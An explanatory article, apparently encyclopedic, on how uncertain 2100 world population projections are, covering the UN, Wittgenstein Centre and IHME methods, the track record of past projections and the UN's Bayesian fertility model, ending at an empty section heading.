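# How uncertain are century-scale population projections, and what rests on them?

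## What is a population projection, and who makes the ones that reach 2100?

A population projection is a calculation of how many people will be alive at a future date, given assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Governments use projections to plan schools and pensions, and climate researchers use them to estimate how many people will emit greenhouse gases or live with the consequences. Projections are also used in macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects, because arguments about economic growth or human extinction often depend on how many people there will be. Three institutions produce much-cited projections for 2100, with central figures ranging from about 8.8 billion to 10.2 billion people, a gap roughly the size of India's population.

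### The three producers

The highest of these figures comes from the United Nations (UN), whose Population Division has published global projections since 1951. *World Population Prospects 2024* projects in its medium variant, the UN's central path, that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. In October 2026, the Population Division's website still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

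The Wittgenstein Centre for Demography and Global Human Capital brings together the Austrian Academy of Sciences, the University of Vienna and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. IIASA's *Update of the human core of the SSPs* summarises the Centre's 2023 projections, in which world population peaks at 10.13 billion in 2080 and falls to 9.88 billion in 2100. The Centre divides each country's people by schooling as well as by age and sex. Its projections provide the population figures for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about future development that climate researchers use in common.

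The lowest of the three comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a University of Washington institute best known for estimating the causes of death and illness worldwide. IHME's *Health forecasting* page gives a peak of 9.73 billion people in 2064 and a total of 8.79 billion in 2100. IHME has since published new fertility forecasts to 2100, in *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories*, but in May 2025 its forecasting page still showed population totals from 2020.

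Some other producers project larger populations. KC, Dhakad and colleagues (2024), in *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections*, compare the Wittgenstein figures with a US Census Bureau series that reaches 10.7 billion in 2100, even though that series leaves out the United States after 2060.

### How the cohort-component method works

All three institutions do their accounting in the same way, with the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. For any population over any stretch of time:

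population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + net migration

Net migration is arrivals minus departures, so it is zero for the world as a whole. In the Wittgenstein Centre's medium scenario, for example, KC and colleagues start with 7,802.0 million people in 2020, add 670.3 million births over five years, subtract 323.6 million deaths and get 8,148.7 million in 2025.

This equation is not enough for long-range projections, because births and deaths depend heavily on age. The cohort-component method therefore applies it to each age group separately. For example, an invented island has 2,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are under 30, 700 are 30 to 59, and 300 are 60 to 89. Half of each group are women. Women have all their children at age 30, an average of 1.8 each, and nobody lives past 90. A demographer would project the island's population 30 years ahead as follows.

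1. Age each group and subtract the deaths. If 95 per cent of the youngest group survive, 950 people move up into the middle group. If 80 per cent of the middle group survive, 560 people move up into the oldest group. The 300 people who were in the oldest group all die.
2. Add the births. Every woman now under 30 will reach 30 during the period (ignoring the few who die first), so 500 women have 900 children. If 95 per cent of those children are alive at the end of the period, the new youngest group has 855 people.
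3. Adjust for migration. If 50 more adults leave the island than arrive, the middle group shrinks from 950 to 900.

The island now has 2,315 people, which matches the equation: 2,000 plus 900 births, minus 535 deaths, minus 50 migrants. The demographer then repeats the procedure on the new population. With the same birth and survival rates and no further migration, the results are these:

| Year | Under 30 | 30 to 59 | 60 to 89 | Total |
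|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 855 | 900 | 560 | 2,315 |
| 60 | 731 | 812 | 720 | 2,263 |
| 90 | 625 | 694 | 650 | 1,969 |

Real projections use much finer steps than the island example. The UN tracks each year of age from 0 to 130, one calendar year at a time, for 237 countries and areas. The Wittgenstein Centre works in five-year periods and IHME in weeks. But the logic is the same, and so is the main limitation. Somebody has to supply the future birth, death and migration rates first, which is why the UN's methodology report describes the procedure as "not a complete projection method on its own". Given the same rates and the same starting population, the three institutions would get nearly the same answer. Their starting populations are close, and the Wittgenstein Centre takes its own from the UN's 2022 edition. Most of the disagreement about 2100 therefore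 comes from the rates, especially the birth rates.

### Measuring births

The island's women have 1.8 children each, all at the same age. Real women have children over about three decades, and demographers have two main ways of summarizing those births as a single number.

The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the birth rates of a single year. To calculate it, demographers add up that year's birth rates at each age. If 6 in every 100 women gave birth at each age from 20 to 49, the TFR would be 30 × 0.06, or 1.8. The figure is available almost immediately, but it describes no actual woman, since nobody passes through every age in one calendar year. When women start having children later, the TFR can fall for a while even if they end up with as many children as their mothers did, because younger women are postponing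 births and have not yet reached the ages at which they will have them.

Completed cohort fertility avoids this problem. It is the average number of children born to women of one birth year by the end of their childbearing years, so delaying births does not distort it. But the final figure for women born in 2000 will not be available until about 2050. Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*, calculate cohort measures from the UN's data for women born between 1935 and 2055. For the later cohorts, many of whom are not yet born, these measures are projections.

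Either number matters mainly by comparison with the replacement level, the fertility at which each generation just replaces itself. In countries with low child mortality this is about 2.1 children per woman. It exceeds 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born, typically about 105 for every 100, and because a few girls die before they can become mothers. If 48.8 per cent of babies are girls and 97.6 per cent of those girls survive to the age at which their mothers had them, then 2.1 children include 2.1 × 0.488 × 0.976 = 1.0 surviving daughters. This average number of surviving daughters per woman is the net reproduction rate, and if it stays below 1, the population eventually shrinks. Replacement is somewhat higher than 2.1 for the world as a whole because more girls die young in poor countries. The UN's 2024 estimate of the global TFR was 2.3, already close to replacement, and more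 than half of all countries and areas were below 2.1.

Fertility on the invented island is below replacement from the first day, yet the island's population grows by 16 per cent in 30 years and is still above its original size after 60. This is population momentum, growth that continues after fertility falls to replacement level or below because many people are still young. The island starts with far more people under 30 than over 60. As these young people age, they have children and fill the older age groups. World population is growing partly for the same reason. The United Nations attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the population increase it projects up to 2054, to today's youthful age structure. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s.

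Momentum also explains why the peak comes so late. In the Wittgenstein Centre's medium scenario, births stay near 670 million per five-year period until about 2040, then fall to 463 million at the end of the century. Deaths dip slightly in the late 2020s as the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic ends, then rise continuously from 322 million in 2025–2030 to 558 million in 2095–2100 as the large generations grow old. The population peaks in 2080, when deaths overtake births.

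### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

Strictly speaking, a projection states only what follows from certain assumptions. The table above is a correct projection of the island whether or not its women go on having 1.8 children each. A forecast is a claim about what to expect, so it can turn out to be wrong. A scenario is a set of assumptions chosen to explore one possible future, which need not be likely. For instance, *Long-term population projections* (2024), a study in *PLoS One*, projects the world's population past 2100 both with fertility staying below replacement and with fertility recovering.

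The Wittgenstein Centre's five pathways lead to very different populations in 2100. KC and colleagues project 7.4 billion if education and health care improve rapidly, and 14.5 billion if development stalls and fertility stays high in poor countries. Neither figure comes with a probability, so the range between them is not a margin of error.

The UN, the Wittgenstein Centre and IHME all offer their central figure as a best guess, and it seems fair to judge it as one. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), an article on a widely used statistics website, cautions that the UN's figures are "projections, not predictions". But the UN averages several thousand simulated futures to produce its medium variant, and it puts the probability that the world's population will peak this century at 80 per cent, which is a forecast by any ordinary standard. IIASA describes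 the Wittgenstein Centre's medium scenario as the most likely one, and IHME calls its numbers forecasts.

### Why fertility dominates over a century

Of the three components, fertility has by far the largest effect on the distant future. The invented island gives a sense of the difference. If its women have 1.3 children each instead of 1.8, the population after 30 years is about 2,080 rather than 2,315, a gap of 10 per cent. After 90 years it is about 1,070 rather than 1,969, a gap of 46 per cent. Now keep fertility at 1.8 and suppose that medicine improves greatly, so that 95 per cent of the middle group survive into the oldest group instead of 80 per cent. After 90 years the island has about 2,090 people, only 6 per cent more than before. (The effect would be larger if people also began to live well past 90.)

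The reason is that children who are never born do not have children either. Longer lives add people once, at the older end, while a lower birth rate makes each generation smaller than the one before. Where nearly all girls already survive to adulthood, the size of a generation relative to the previous one is roughly

TFR ÷ 2.1

which is the net reproduction rate in simplified form. At a TFR of 1.8 the ratio is about 0.86, and three generations of this leave 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or about 63 per cent of the starting generation. At 1.3 the ratio is about 0.62, and three generations leave about 24 per cent. Three generations take roughly 90 years. Half a child per woman, which looks like a modest disagreement about family size, thus makes the last generation more than two and a half times larger or smaller.

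This rule of thumb assumes that fertility is constant and the same everywhere, and that the replacement level is 2.1 even where child mortality makes it higher. It also gives the size of a generation, not of the whole population. Several generations are alive at once, and momentum and longer lives keep the total up for decades after births start to fall, so world population in 2100 will not be 63 per cent of today's even if global fertility drops to 1.8 tomorrow.

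The rule works well over longer periods when fertility is held constant. *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, an article by the American campaign group Population Connection, reports on a study in which a global TFR of 1.2 cuts the population by about 40 per cent per generation and by 98 per cent over two centuries. The rule gives 43 per cent per generation and 98 per cent over seven generations.

The rule does less well when countries start from very different positions. KC (2026), in *Humanity after the peak*, extends the Wittgenstein scenarios to 2300. In the middle scenario, all countries gradually converge on a TFR of 1.75, and the world falls to about 4.2 billion people, or 42 per cent of its size in 2100. Under the rule, only about 30 per cent would remain. Much of the difference probably comes from the slow convergence. According to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population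 hits its peak?* (2026), 23 countries with 28 per cent of the world's people are still growing in 2100. KC also tests long-run rates of 1.50 and 2.00. The rule at least shows how much the long-run rate matters, since after 200 years about 11 per cent of the starting generation would remain at 1.50 and 72 per cent at 2.00. Across the four pathways that KC extends, the highest population is less than twice the lowest in 2100 and about 16 times the lowest in 2300.

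## How accurate have past projections been?

Scientists were forecasting population decades ahead before the UN began its regular series in 1951, and their long-range results were poor. In 1920 the American biologist Raymond Pearl and his colleague Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape towards a fixed ceiling, to past US census counts:

population = K ÷ (1 + a × e^(−bt))

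Here K is the ceiling, t is time, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the past. The formula does not use births, deaths or ages. Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States was 197 million. Their curve was still close in 1950, giving 149 million when the census counted about 151 million. For 2000 it gives 185 million, 34 per cent below the census count of 281 million. Pearl's 1924 curve for the whole world levelled off at about 2 billion people, a number the world passed around 1930, and by 2000 that ceiling was two-thirds below the actual population.

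In 1945 the American demographer Frank Notestein, later the first director of the UN's Population Division, projected that the world's population would be 3.3 billion in 2000. It reached that number in the mid-1960s, and the UN now estimates that the population in 2000 was about 6.17 billion, so his projection was 47 per cent too low. The projection was too low mainly because death rates in Asia, Africa and Latin America fell much faster after the Second World War than demographers had expected.

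The UN's first edition, in 1951, repeated the mistake. It projected roughly 3.0 to 3.6 billion people for 1980, but the actual figure was 4.44 billion, so the top of the range was 18 per cent too low. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) cites the demographer Nico Keilman's study of the UN's projections from 1950 to 1995, which found that those from the 1950s were often out by more than 10 per cent. Yet the UN's 1958 edition came within 4 per cent of the actual population in 2000, more than 40 years ahead. Accuracy varied this much because the UN's information changed a great deal during the 1950s. China's 1953 census, for example, counted about 583 million people, over 100 million more than the UN had been assuming. By 1958 it was also clear that death rates were falling.

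### World totals and single countries

A detailed test of the later record is the US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the work of an expert panel. The panel took nine sets of country projections published between 1972 and 1994, four by the UN, four by the World Bank and one by the US Census Bureau. At five-year steps up to 2000, it compared each projected population with the estimate the UN published in 1998, for as many as 219 countries. The error for each country was

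(projected population − estimated population) ÷ estimated population

The panel averaged these errors in two ways. The bias keeps the plus and minus signs, so overestimates and underestimates offset each other, and the average shows whether projections ran too high or too low. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and shows how far off a typical projection was.

The panel also checked how well the UN's projections from 1958 onwards had predicted the world's population in 2000. All were too high, by 1 to 7 per cent, and only the 1968 edition missed by more than 4 per cent. The panel's main explanation was that fertility in several countries had fallen faster in the 1990s than earlier trends suggested.

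These percentages were measured against the UN's 1998 estimate for 2000, 6.06 billion, which is about 110 million below its present figure. Against the present figure, the 1958 projection's error falls from 3.6 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the 1968 projection's from 7 per cent to about 5 per cent. The projections from the mid-1990s turn out slightly too low, so "all too high", a fair verdict in 2000, no longer quite holds. Our World in Data compared UN projections from editions back to 1968 with the UN's 2022 estimates. It found that most projections of world population up to 2020 were within 1 to 2 per cent and none was off by more than 5 per cent.

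Projections for single countries were much less accurate. The table gives the National Research Council's averages in per cent. The last two columns show the results of assuming instead that each country's recent growth rate would continue, or that its population would not change.

| Years ahead | Bias | Mean absolute error | Error with constant growth | Error with constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
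| 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 30.6 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 17.2 | 22.6 | 41.0 |

In the panel's comparison, the agencies' projections were less accurate than simple constant-growth forecasts for the first ten years but more accurate at 20 years and beyond. The comparison is biased against the agencies, because the panel started its simple forecasts from the corrected 1998 figures for each country, while the agencies had to use whatever estimates they had at the time. Modelling births and deaths separately does seem to improve on constant growth, though by less than one might expect.

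Errors also varied widely around the averages. Ten years ahead, projections for eight countries in ten were within 10 per cent of the later estimate. Thirty years ahead, one projection in ten was more than 30 per cent too high and another one in ten was more than 20 per cent too low. The largest errors were in the Middle East and North Africa, where 25-year projections missed by almost 25 per cent on average, partly because nobody foresaw the movements of migrants.

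The National Research Council cites an earlier study in which the UN's population growth forecasts from the late 1960s had about a third less error than those from the late 1950s. From the 1970s on, the Council's panel found only slight further gains when it compared projections of the same length. Recent projections have smaller errors mostly because less time has passed since demographers made them.

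### Too many children, too few old people

The errors varied by age. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN projected 12 per cent too many children under 5 and 12 per cent too few people aged 80 and over. Keilman found the same pattern in Europe. Demographers expected birth rates to fall less than they did and underestimated survival at older ages, especially for women.

For people aged about 15 to 64, the errors for major world regions stayed within 2 per cent. Most of these people were already alive when the demographers made the projection, and few people die at those ages. The range of ages with small errors narrows as the projection lengthens, since after 20 years the projected number of people under 20 depends on the assumed birth rates.

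The two errors partly cancel out in the total, so a projection with too many babies and too few pensioners can be nearly right about total population while misjudging the number of old people per child. A nearly correct total would have given a finance ministry too much confidence in the projection when planning pensions and schools.

China and Sub-Saharan Africa were exceptions to this pattern. Projections for China had too few children and too many old people. Twenty-year projections for Sub-Saharan Africa overestimated life expectancy by almost 5 years. The National Research Council lists weak economic growth, slow development of health systems and the HIV/AIDS epidemic as possible reasons. Its panel also found that longer-range fertility projections for the region were somewhat too low, while those for most other regions were too high.

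### Why errors cancel in the world total

A world projection can be off by a few per cent even when the country projections in it are off by 17 per cent on average, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Suppose a demographer projects 110 million people for one country and 92 million for another, and each turns out to have 100 million. The average country error is 9 per cent, but the combined projection of 202 million is only 1 per cent above the true total of 200 million.

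With many countries the effect can be very strong. For N countries of equal size whose errors have a typical size s, the typical error of the total is

s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ N)

where r is the correlation between countries' errors, zero if they are unrelated and one if they all move together. With 200 countries, s at 17 per cent and r at zero, the typical error of the total is only 1.2 per cent. If r is just 0.1, it is 5.5 per cent. Adding more countries hardly helps after that, because what remains is the part of the error that countries have in common.

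The National Research Council found that 20-year projections were off by 19 per cent on average for countries with under a million people, but by only 4 per cent for those with 100 million or more. The largest countries hold about 60 per cent of the world's people, and demographers take more care over them. Errors in projected migration also drop out of the world total, since net migration for the world is zero. And populations change slowly. Under the World Bank's 1998 projections, about half of the people then living would still be alive in 2050.

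The cancelling of errors between countries is a good reason to trust a world total for the next few decades, but a weaker one for distant dates, because errors don't cancel when a fall in birth rates spreads from country to country. The table shows a mild form of this in the bias, which grew from under 1 per cent at five years to nearly 6 per cent at thirty, mostly because fertility fell in many places at once.

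### Errors in the starting population

The first row of the table gives an error of 3.3 per cent for a projection of zero years because demographers do not know exactly how many people are alive today. They work from the latest census, which may be ten or more years old, and bring it up to date with estimates of births, deaths and migration since. Later censuses often show that the resulting population figure was wrong. Between 1951 and 1996, the UN changed its yearbook estimate of the world's population in 1950 seventeen times, thirteen of them upwards.

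Nigeria is the best-known case. Its 1991 census counted about 89 million people, and demographers had to cut their estimates of the population by almost 30 per cent. Every earlier projection for Nigeria had therefore started from a population that was far too high. If the starting figure is 30 per cent too high, the projection will still be 30 per cent too high a generation later, even if all the rates are right.

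In most countries the error in the starting population is smaller, and other errors later exceed it. The National Research Council calculated that starting-population errors accounted for at least 60 per cent of the bias in 5-year projections, about 20 per cent in 20-year projections and about 10 per cent in 30-year projections. In a forecast to 2100, the starting count matters much less than birth rates.

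Population data may now be getting worse after decades of improvement. India, the most populous country, last held a census in 2011. It postponed the 2021 round, and the new count's reference date is 1 March 2027 for most of the country. Nigeria last held a census in 2006 and postponed the one planned for 2023. In countries without good birth registers, demographers also rely on household surveys, in which interviewers ask women about every child they have had. In February 2025 the US government ended the Demographic and Health Surveys, which it had funded since 1984 and which had covered about 90 countries. The Gates Foundation has since paid for some of the unfinished surveys.

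The panel found that 30-year projections missed by 15 per cent on average for countries that had held a census in the 1990s, and by 21 per cent for those that had not. Estimates differ even for the world as a whole. Our World in Data points out that the UN's figure for 2023 was about 66 million, or 0.8 per cent, higher than the US Census Bureau's. Several UN projections have been praised for errors of about 1 per cent, which is roughly the size of that disagreement.

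### Births since the last UN edition

The UN's most recent projections can be tested only against their first few years, and for those years births are more informative than population. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) compares recent birth counts with the UN's figures. In 37 countries, births were about 1.65 million, or 9.3 per cent, lower than the UN had projected.

The percentages imply that the UN had projected about 17.7 million births in these countries, or roughly 13 per cent of the 134 million or so children born in the world each year. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, a news report on the paper, gives the total but not how the economists chose the 37 countries. If these are all the countries with prompt and reliable birth registers, the shortfall is strong evidence about that group, though not about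 countries with poor data. If they are countries where births had conspicuously fallen, 9.3 per cent would overstate the typical error. Fernández-Villaverde's interest in the question did begin with one region, Latin America. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Family of three*, he updates a collection of the region's official birth statistics every year and began to notice in 2019 that the UN was too optimistic.

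Some individual gaps are very large. The UN had estimated 705,000 births in Colombia in one year, but the national statistical agency counted 510,000, which is 28 per cent fewer. This comparison is quoted in *Fact Check*, in which the British campaign group Population Matters examines Fernández-Villaverde's earlier claims. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, another summary of the 2026 paper, lists Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines among the countries where new data were below the UN's figures.

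Registered births can fall short even when actual births do not, because some parents register a child years late or not at all, and recent counts are often provisional. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (MPIDR) in Germany defines the completeness of registration as registered births divided by true births, but the true number is unknown. The UN's own estimate could stand in for it, but that would be useless here, since any UN error would then look like incomplete registration. Late registration could therefore account for part of the 9.3 per cent, though it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as Colombia's.

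The correction is much smaller for the world as a whole. A shortfall of 1.65 million births is about 1.2 per cent of the world total, which would lower the UN's global fertility figure for 2026 from 2.23 children per woman to about 2.20. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's own estimate is no more than 2.19, which they place just below the replacement level. They warn that the margin of error in the statistics may be larger than the difference.

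A check on total population would not have shown any of this. If births in every country were 9.3 per cent below projection, there would be about 62 million fewer people than projected after five years, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. After 30 years the gap would be around 370 million, or about 4 per cent, not counting the children that the missing people would have had. The UN owes its good reputation to small errors in total population, but a projection could have errors that small and still get fertility badly wrong.

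### South Korea

South Korea is the clearest case of such a fertility error, and its birth registers are good enough to rule out late registration as the cause. Its TFR fell from 4.5 in 1970 to 0.75 in 2024, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. The table compares the UN's medium projections, rounded to one decimal place, with the figures the national statistical office later recorded.

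| UN edition | Period | Projected TFR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2015–2020 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2019 | 2020–2025 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2022 | 2023 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 2024 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

In the first three editions, the UN projected that South Korea's fertility would roughly hold steady or begin to recover from the most recent level it knew of, and each time fertility dropped further. The 2017 edition missed by nearly 30 per cent in a five-year period that was already under way. The 2019 edition implied about 350,000 births in 2023, but the country registered 230,000. Fernández-Villaverde uses South Korea as an example in a general criticism of the rebound that the UN builds into its projections, and Pielke (2025) endorses that criticism in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think*.

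By 2024 the UN had lowered its projections for South Korea, but fertility rose that year, to slightly above the UN's figure. Aris reports a second annual rise, to about 0.8, in 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Updated Population Estimates and Projections for 34 Countries* (2024) put the country's TFR for 2024 at 0.68, about 9 per cent too low, even though it came out in November, when most of the year's babies had already been born. Forecasters who had been slow to expect the fall also missed the small recovery. Two years of rises from such a low base hardly vindicate the older projections, but they show the risk of simply extending the latest trend downwards.

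This had little effect on South Korea's projected total population. The 2019 edition projected 120,000 more births for 2023 than occurred, which is about 0.2 per cent of the population. The effect will show later, when a third fewer people than projected reach the age to work and have children.

### No projection has yet run for a century

A forecast for 2100 made today has to hold for 74 years, but the longest test in the panel's evaluation covers 42. The UN's first global projections, published 75 years ago, ran only to 1980. In the panel's results, the average country error grew by about 2.5 percentage points for every extra five years. Extending that trend would give an error of about 40 per cent by the end of the century, but there is no evidence that errors keep growing in a straight line. They could level off if countries' birth rates settle close together, or accelerate as errors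 in births compound from one generation to the next.

The nine sets of projections in the evaluation are also closer to one or two independent tests than to nine. They all ended in 2000 and covered many of the same years, so they shared surprises such as the AIDS epidemic and the rapid fall of fertility in the 1990s.

Most important, nearly all of the evidence comes from a time when world fertility was well above replacement. Demographers then had to judge how fast high birth rates would fall, and they could look to countries where this had already happened. For 2100 they have to judge where low birth rates will settle, and few countries have had very low fertility for more than a generation. The National Research Council wrote in 2000 that once fertility is low, further change is "largely indeterminate", although it thought sustained rates well above two children unlikely. South Korea's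 experience since then fits that description. The UN's good projections of world population between 1970 and 2020 are therefore weak evidence of how accurate its projections will be for the second half of this century. Pearl and Reed's curve also did well at first, coming within 2 per cent of the US census after 30 years, but it was 34 per cent too low after 80.

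## How does the United Nations project births to 2100?

Since the 2010 edition of its projections, the UN has used a statistical model to estimate where low birth rates will settle. Before then, an analyst chose one of three standard patterns of decline for each country. Projected fertility fell along that pattern to 1.85 children per woman and stayed there. In countries already below 1.85, it rose by 0.05 every five years until it reached that level. The UN attached no probabilities to these projections, although calls for them went back to 1986. In *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014) describe how they and their colleagues replaced the analyst's choice with curves estimated from countries' records since 1950. The UN issued its first official probabilistic projections in 2015, and in 2022 it moved from five-year to one-year steps.

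The model divides each country's fertility history into three phases. In the first, before the transition to small families, fertility is high and either stable or rising. In the second it falls, usually from between 4 and 8 children per woman to below replacement. In the third it fluctuates around a low long-run level. The UN has judged that every country has left the first phase, so it projects only the other two. It dates the start of the second phase to a country's last high peak in fertility, or to before 1950 if fertility has stayed under 5.5 since then. The third begins when fertility, averaged over five-year periods, has risen twice in a row while below 2.

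### The decline from high fertility

Fertility usually falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears replacement, so its path over time looks like a stretched S running downhill. The model produces this shape by making each year's expected fall depend on the current level:

f(t+1) = f(t) − g(f(t)) + u(t)

Here f(t) is the TFR in year t, g is the expected fall over one year at that level of fertility, and u(t) is a random disturbance that averages zero. The function g is the difference between two S-shaped curves. Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, give a formula that amounts to this:

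g(f) = d ÷ (1 + e^(−4.39 × (f − A) ÷ Δ₃)) − d ÷ (1 + e^(−4.39 × (f − B) ÷ Δ₁))

- d is approximately the largest fall in a single year.
- Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are stretches of the fertility scale, from high to low, in children per woman. As fertility falls through Δ₁, the pace rises from about a tenth of d to nine-tenths. It stays near its maximum through Δ₂ and drops back to a tenth through Δ₃. Δ₄ is the fertility that remains at that point.
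- A and B are the midpoints of the two curves, with A = Δ₄ + Δ₃ ÷ 2 and B = Δ₄ + Δ₃ + Δ₂ + Δ₁ ÷ 2.
- 4.39 is 2 × ln 9, a constant that makes the tenths come out right.

In a hypothetical country with d = 0.10 and stretches of 1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 1.5, fertility falls at an increasing pace from 7 to 5.5 children per woman, and at a slowing pace from 5 to 1.5.

| Current TFR | Expected fall in one year |
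|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

At these rates, fertility takes about 67 years to fall from 5 to 2.

The actual projection for Burkina Faso looks much like this. In a demonstration run by Liu and colleagues, the country's median TFR was 4.98 in 2020, fell by about 0.1 a year at first and reached 1.95 in 2100. The run was shorter than the developers recommend, so the UN's own numbers would differ somewhat. The 80 per cent prediction interval for 2100 was 1.55 to 3.33, and the 95 per cent interval was 1.34 to 4.23. These intervals extend further above the median than below it because a fast decline slows once fertility is low, while a slow decline can leave fertility above 3 for the whole century. The 2020 figure was also uncertain, with an 80 per cent interval of 4.15 to 5.94, because the country's data come largely from surveys.

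### Learning from other countries

Burkina Faso has almost no history below a total fertility rate of 5, so its own data cannot show how fast its fertility will fall from 4 to 3. Countries further along in the decline have more data, but in the five-year version of the model, most still had only 12 or fewer observations from which to estimate five parameters.

The model is therefore hierarchical, which means that it treats each country's parameters as draws from a worldwide distribution and estimates the countries and the distribution together. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. A simplified version for a single parameter is

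estimate = w × country's own figure + (1 − w) × world average, with w = s² ÷ (s² + v²)

where s is the spread between countries and v is the margin of error in the country's own figure. Suppose that countries' maximum yearly declines average 0.12 with a spread of 0.03, and that one country's own data point to 0.20. If the margin of error on that 0.20 is 0.06, w is 0.2 and the estimate is about 0.14. If the margin is only 0.01, w is 0.9 and the estimate is about 0.19. The UN does the equivalent for all the parameters at once, by simulating 250,000 possible curves.

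For countries early in their fertility transition, the projection is therefore based mainly on how fertility fell in other countries. This is reasonable if they follow roughly the same course. The model has no variables for schooling, contraception or income, and the United Nations methodology report for 2024 says that fertility could fall faster than projected if education and family planning spread faster than they have in the past.

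### Why projected fertility rises

Once a country is in the third phase, a different equation applies:

f(t+1) = μ + ρ × (f(t) − μ) + u(t)

Here μ is the country's long-run level of fertility, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between current fertility and μ that remains after one step. As before, u(t) is a random disturbance. If fertility is below μ, its expected next value is higher than its present one. This assumption makes projected fertility recover.

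China illustrates the equation well because the UN's 2024 edition places it in the third phase with a TFR of only 1.01 (Population Connection, *New UN population projections*). The UN estimates μ and ρ separately for each country, but approximate values are enough here. Raftery and colleagues originally estimated ρ at 0.89 per five-year step. The 2024 edition projects an average TFR of 1.62 in 2100 for countries in the third phase, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.33 to 1.85. If μ is 1.62, China's expected TFR after one step is 1.62 + 0.89 × (1.01 − 1.62), or 1.08. The table continues the calculation for three values of μ and adds the rule that the UN used before 2010.

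| Year | μ = 1.33 | μ = 1.62 | μ = 2.1 | Pre-2010 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2049 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| 2074 | 1.23 | 1.43 | 1.76 | 1.51 |
| 2099 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 1.91 | 1.76 |

Fertility rises in every column because 1.01 is below every assumed long-run level. The equation produces this rise even without any sign of a recovery in China. How far fertility rises depends mainly on μ. At a TFR of 1.27, each generation is about 61 per cent as large as the last, and at 1.91, about 91 per cent. Random disturbances matter less. Their typical size is 0.10 per step according to Raftery and colleagues, which adds up to a long-run spread of about 0.22 around μ.

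In the 2010 edition μ was 2.1 for every country. The demographers Stuart Basten, David Coleman and Baochang Gu objected in 2012 that South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan showed no sign of returning to replacement fertility, and that the assumption was based largely on European experience. Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept this, but they changed the model so that μ could differ between countries, with a worldwide average of at most 2.1. Singapore's μ fell from 2.1 to 1.5, while projections for the other 20 countries then in the third phase barely changed. The 2024 edition's average of 1.62 is below the 2.1 assumed in 2010, and the edition projects that the world's TFR will fall from 2.25 in 2024 to 1.84 in 2100, according to *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025).

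### The countries behind the recovery

In 2020 IHME's forecasters argued that the UN had fitted its model of fertility recovery to selected countries and left out several where fertility had stayed low, including Thailand, South Korea, Canada and Greece. They said this led to a projected rebound towards about 1.75 children per woman everywhere.

The objection is right about the selection, because a country enters the third phase only after its fertility has risen twice in a row, which excludes countries that have not recovered. Suppose fertility reaches 1.2 in ten countries, then climbs to 1.6 in five of them and stays at 1.2 in the rest. The average is 1.4, but a model fitted only to the five that climbed would give a long-run level of 1.6 for all ten. This also affects projections for the excluded countries, because every country eventually enters the third phase in the UN's simulations.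 South Korea, for example, then moves towards a level estimated partly from the countries that recovered.

Later editions have changed the list but kept the rule. The 2024 edition uses 39 countries and territories, up from 21 in 2010, and Thailand, South Korea, Canada and Greece are still not among them. Singapore has been dropped. Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao have been added, and their low fertility has probably helped to pull the average down. The rule is easy to meet. China qualified with two rises in its five-year averages, even though its fertility has since fallen to 1.01.

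Of the 39, 31 are in Europe and none is in Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. The UN therefore bases its projections for countries like Nigeria and India after their fertility transitions largely on what happened in places like Denmark and Slovakia.

To support its assumption that fertility will recover, the United Nations cites research on recoveries in many European and East Asian countries, but acknowledges that such increases are not universal. Where fertility has long been low without rising, it projects continued low levels in the near future. This weakens the assumption for the next decade or two but does not remove it. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) also describes recovery towards the long-term level as "built into the model". The size of the resulting error depends on whether recoveries last. According to *The Global Decline in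 Human Fertility*, those in highly developed countries peaked around 2009.

### From fertility paths to populations

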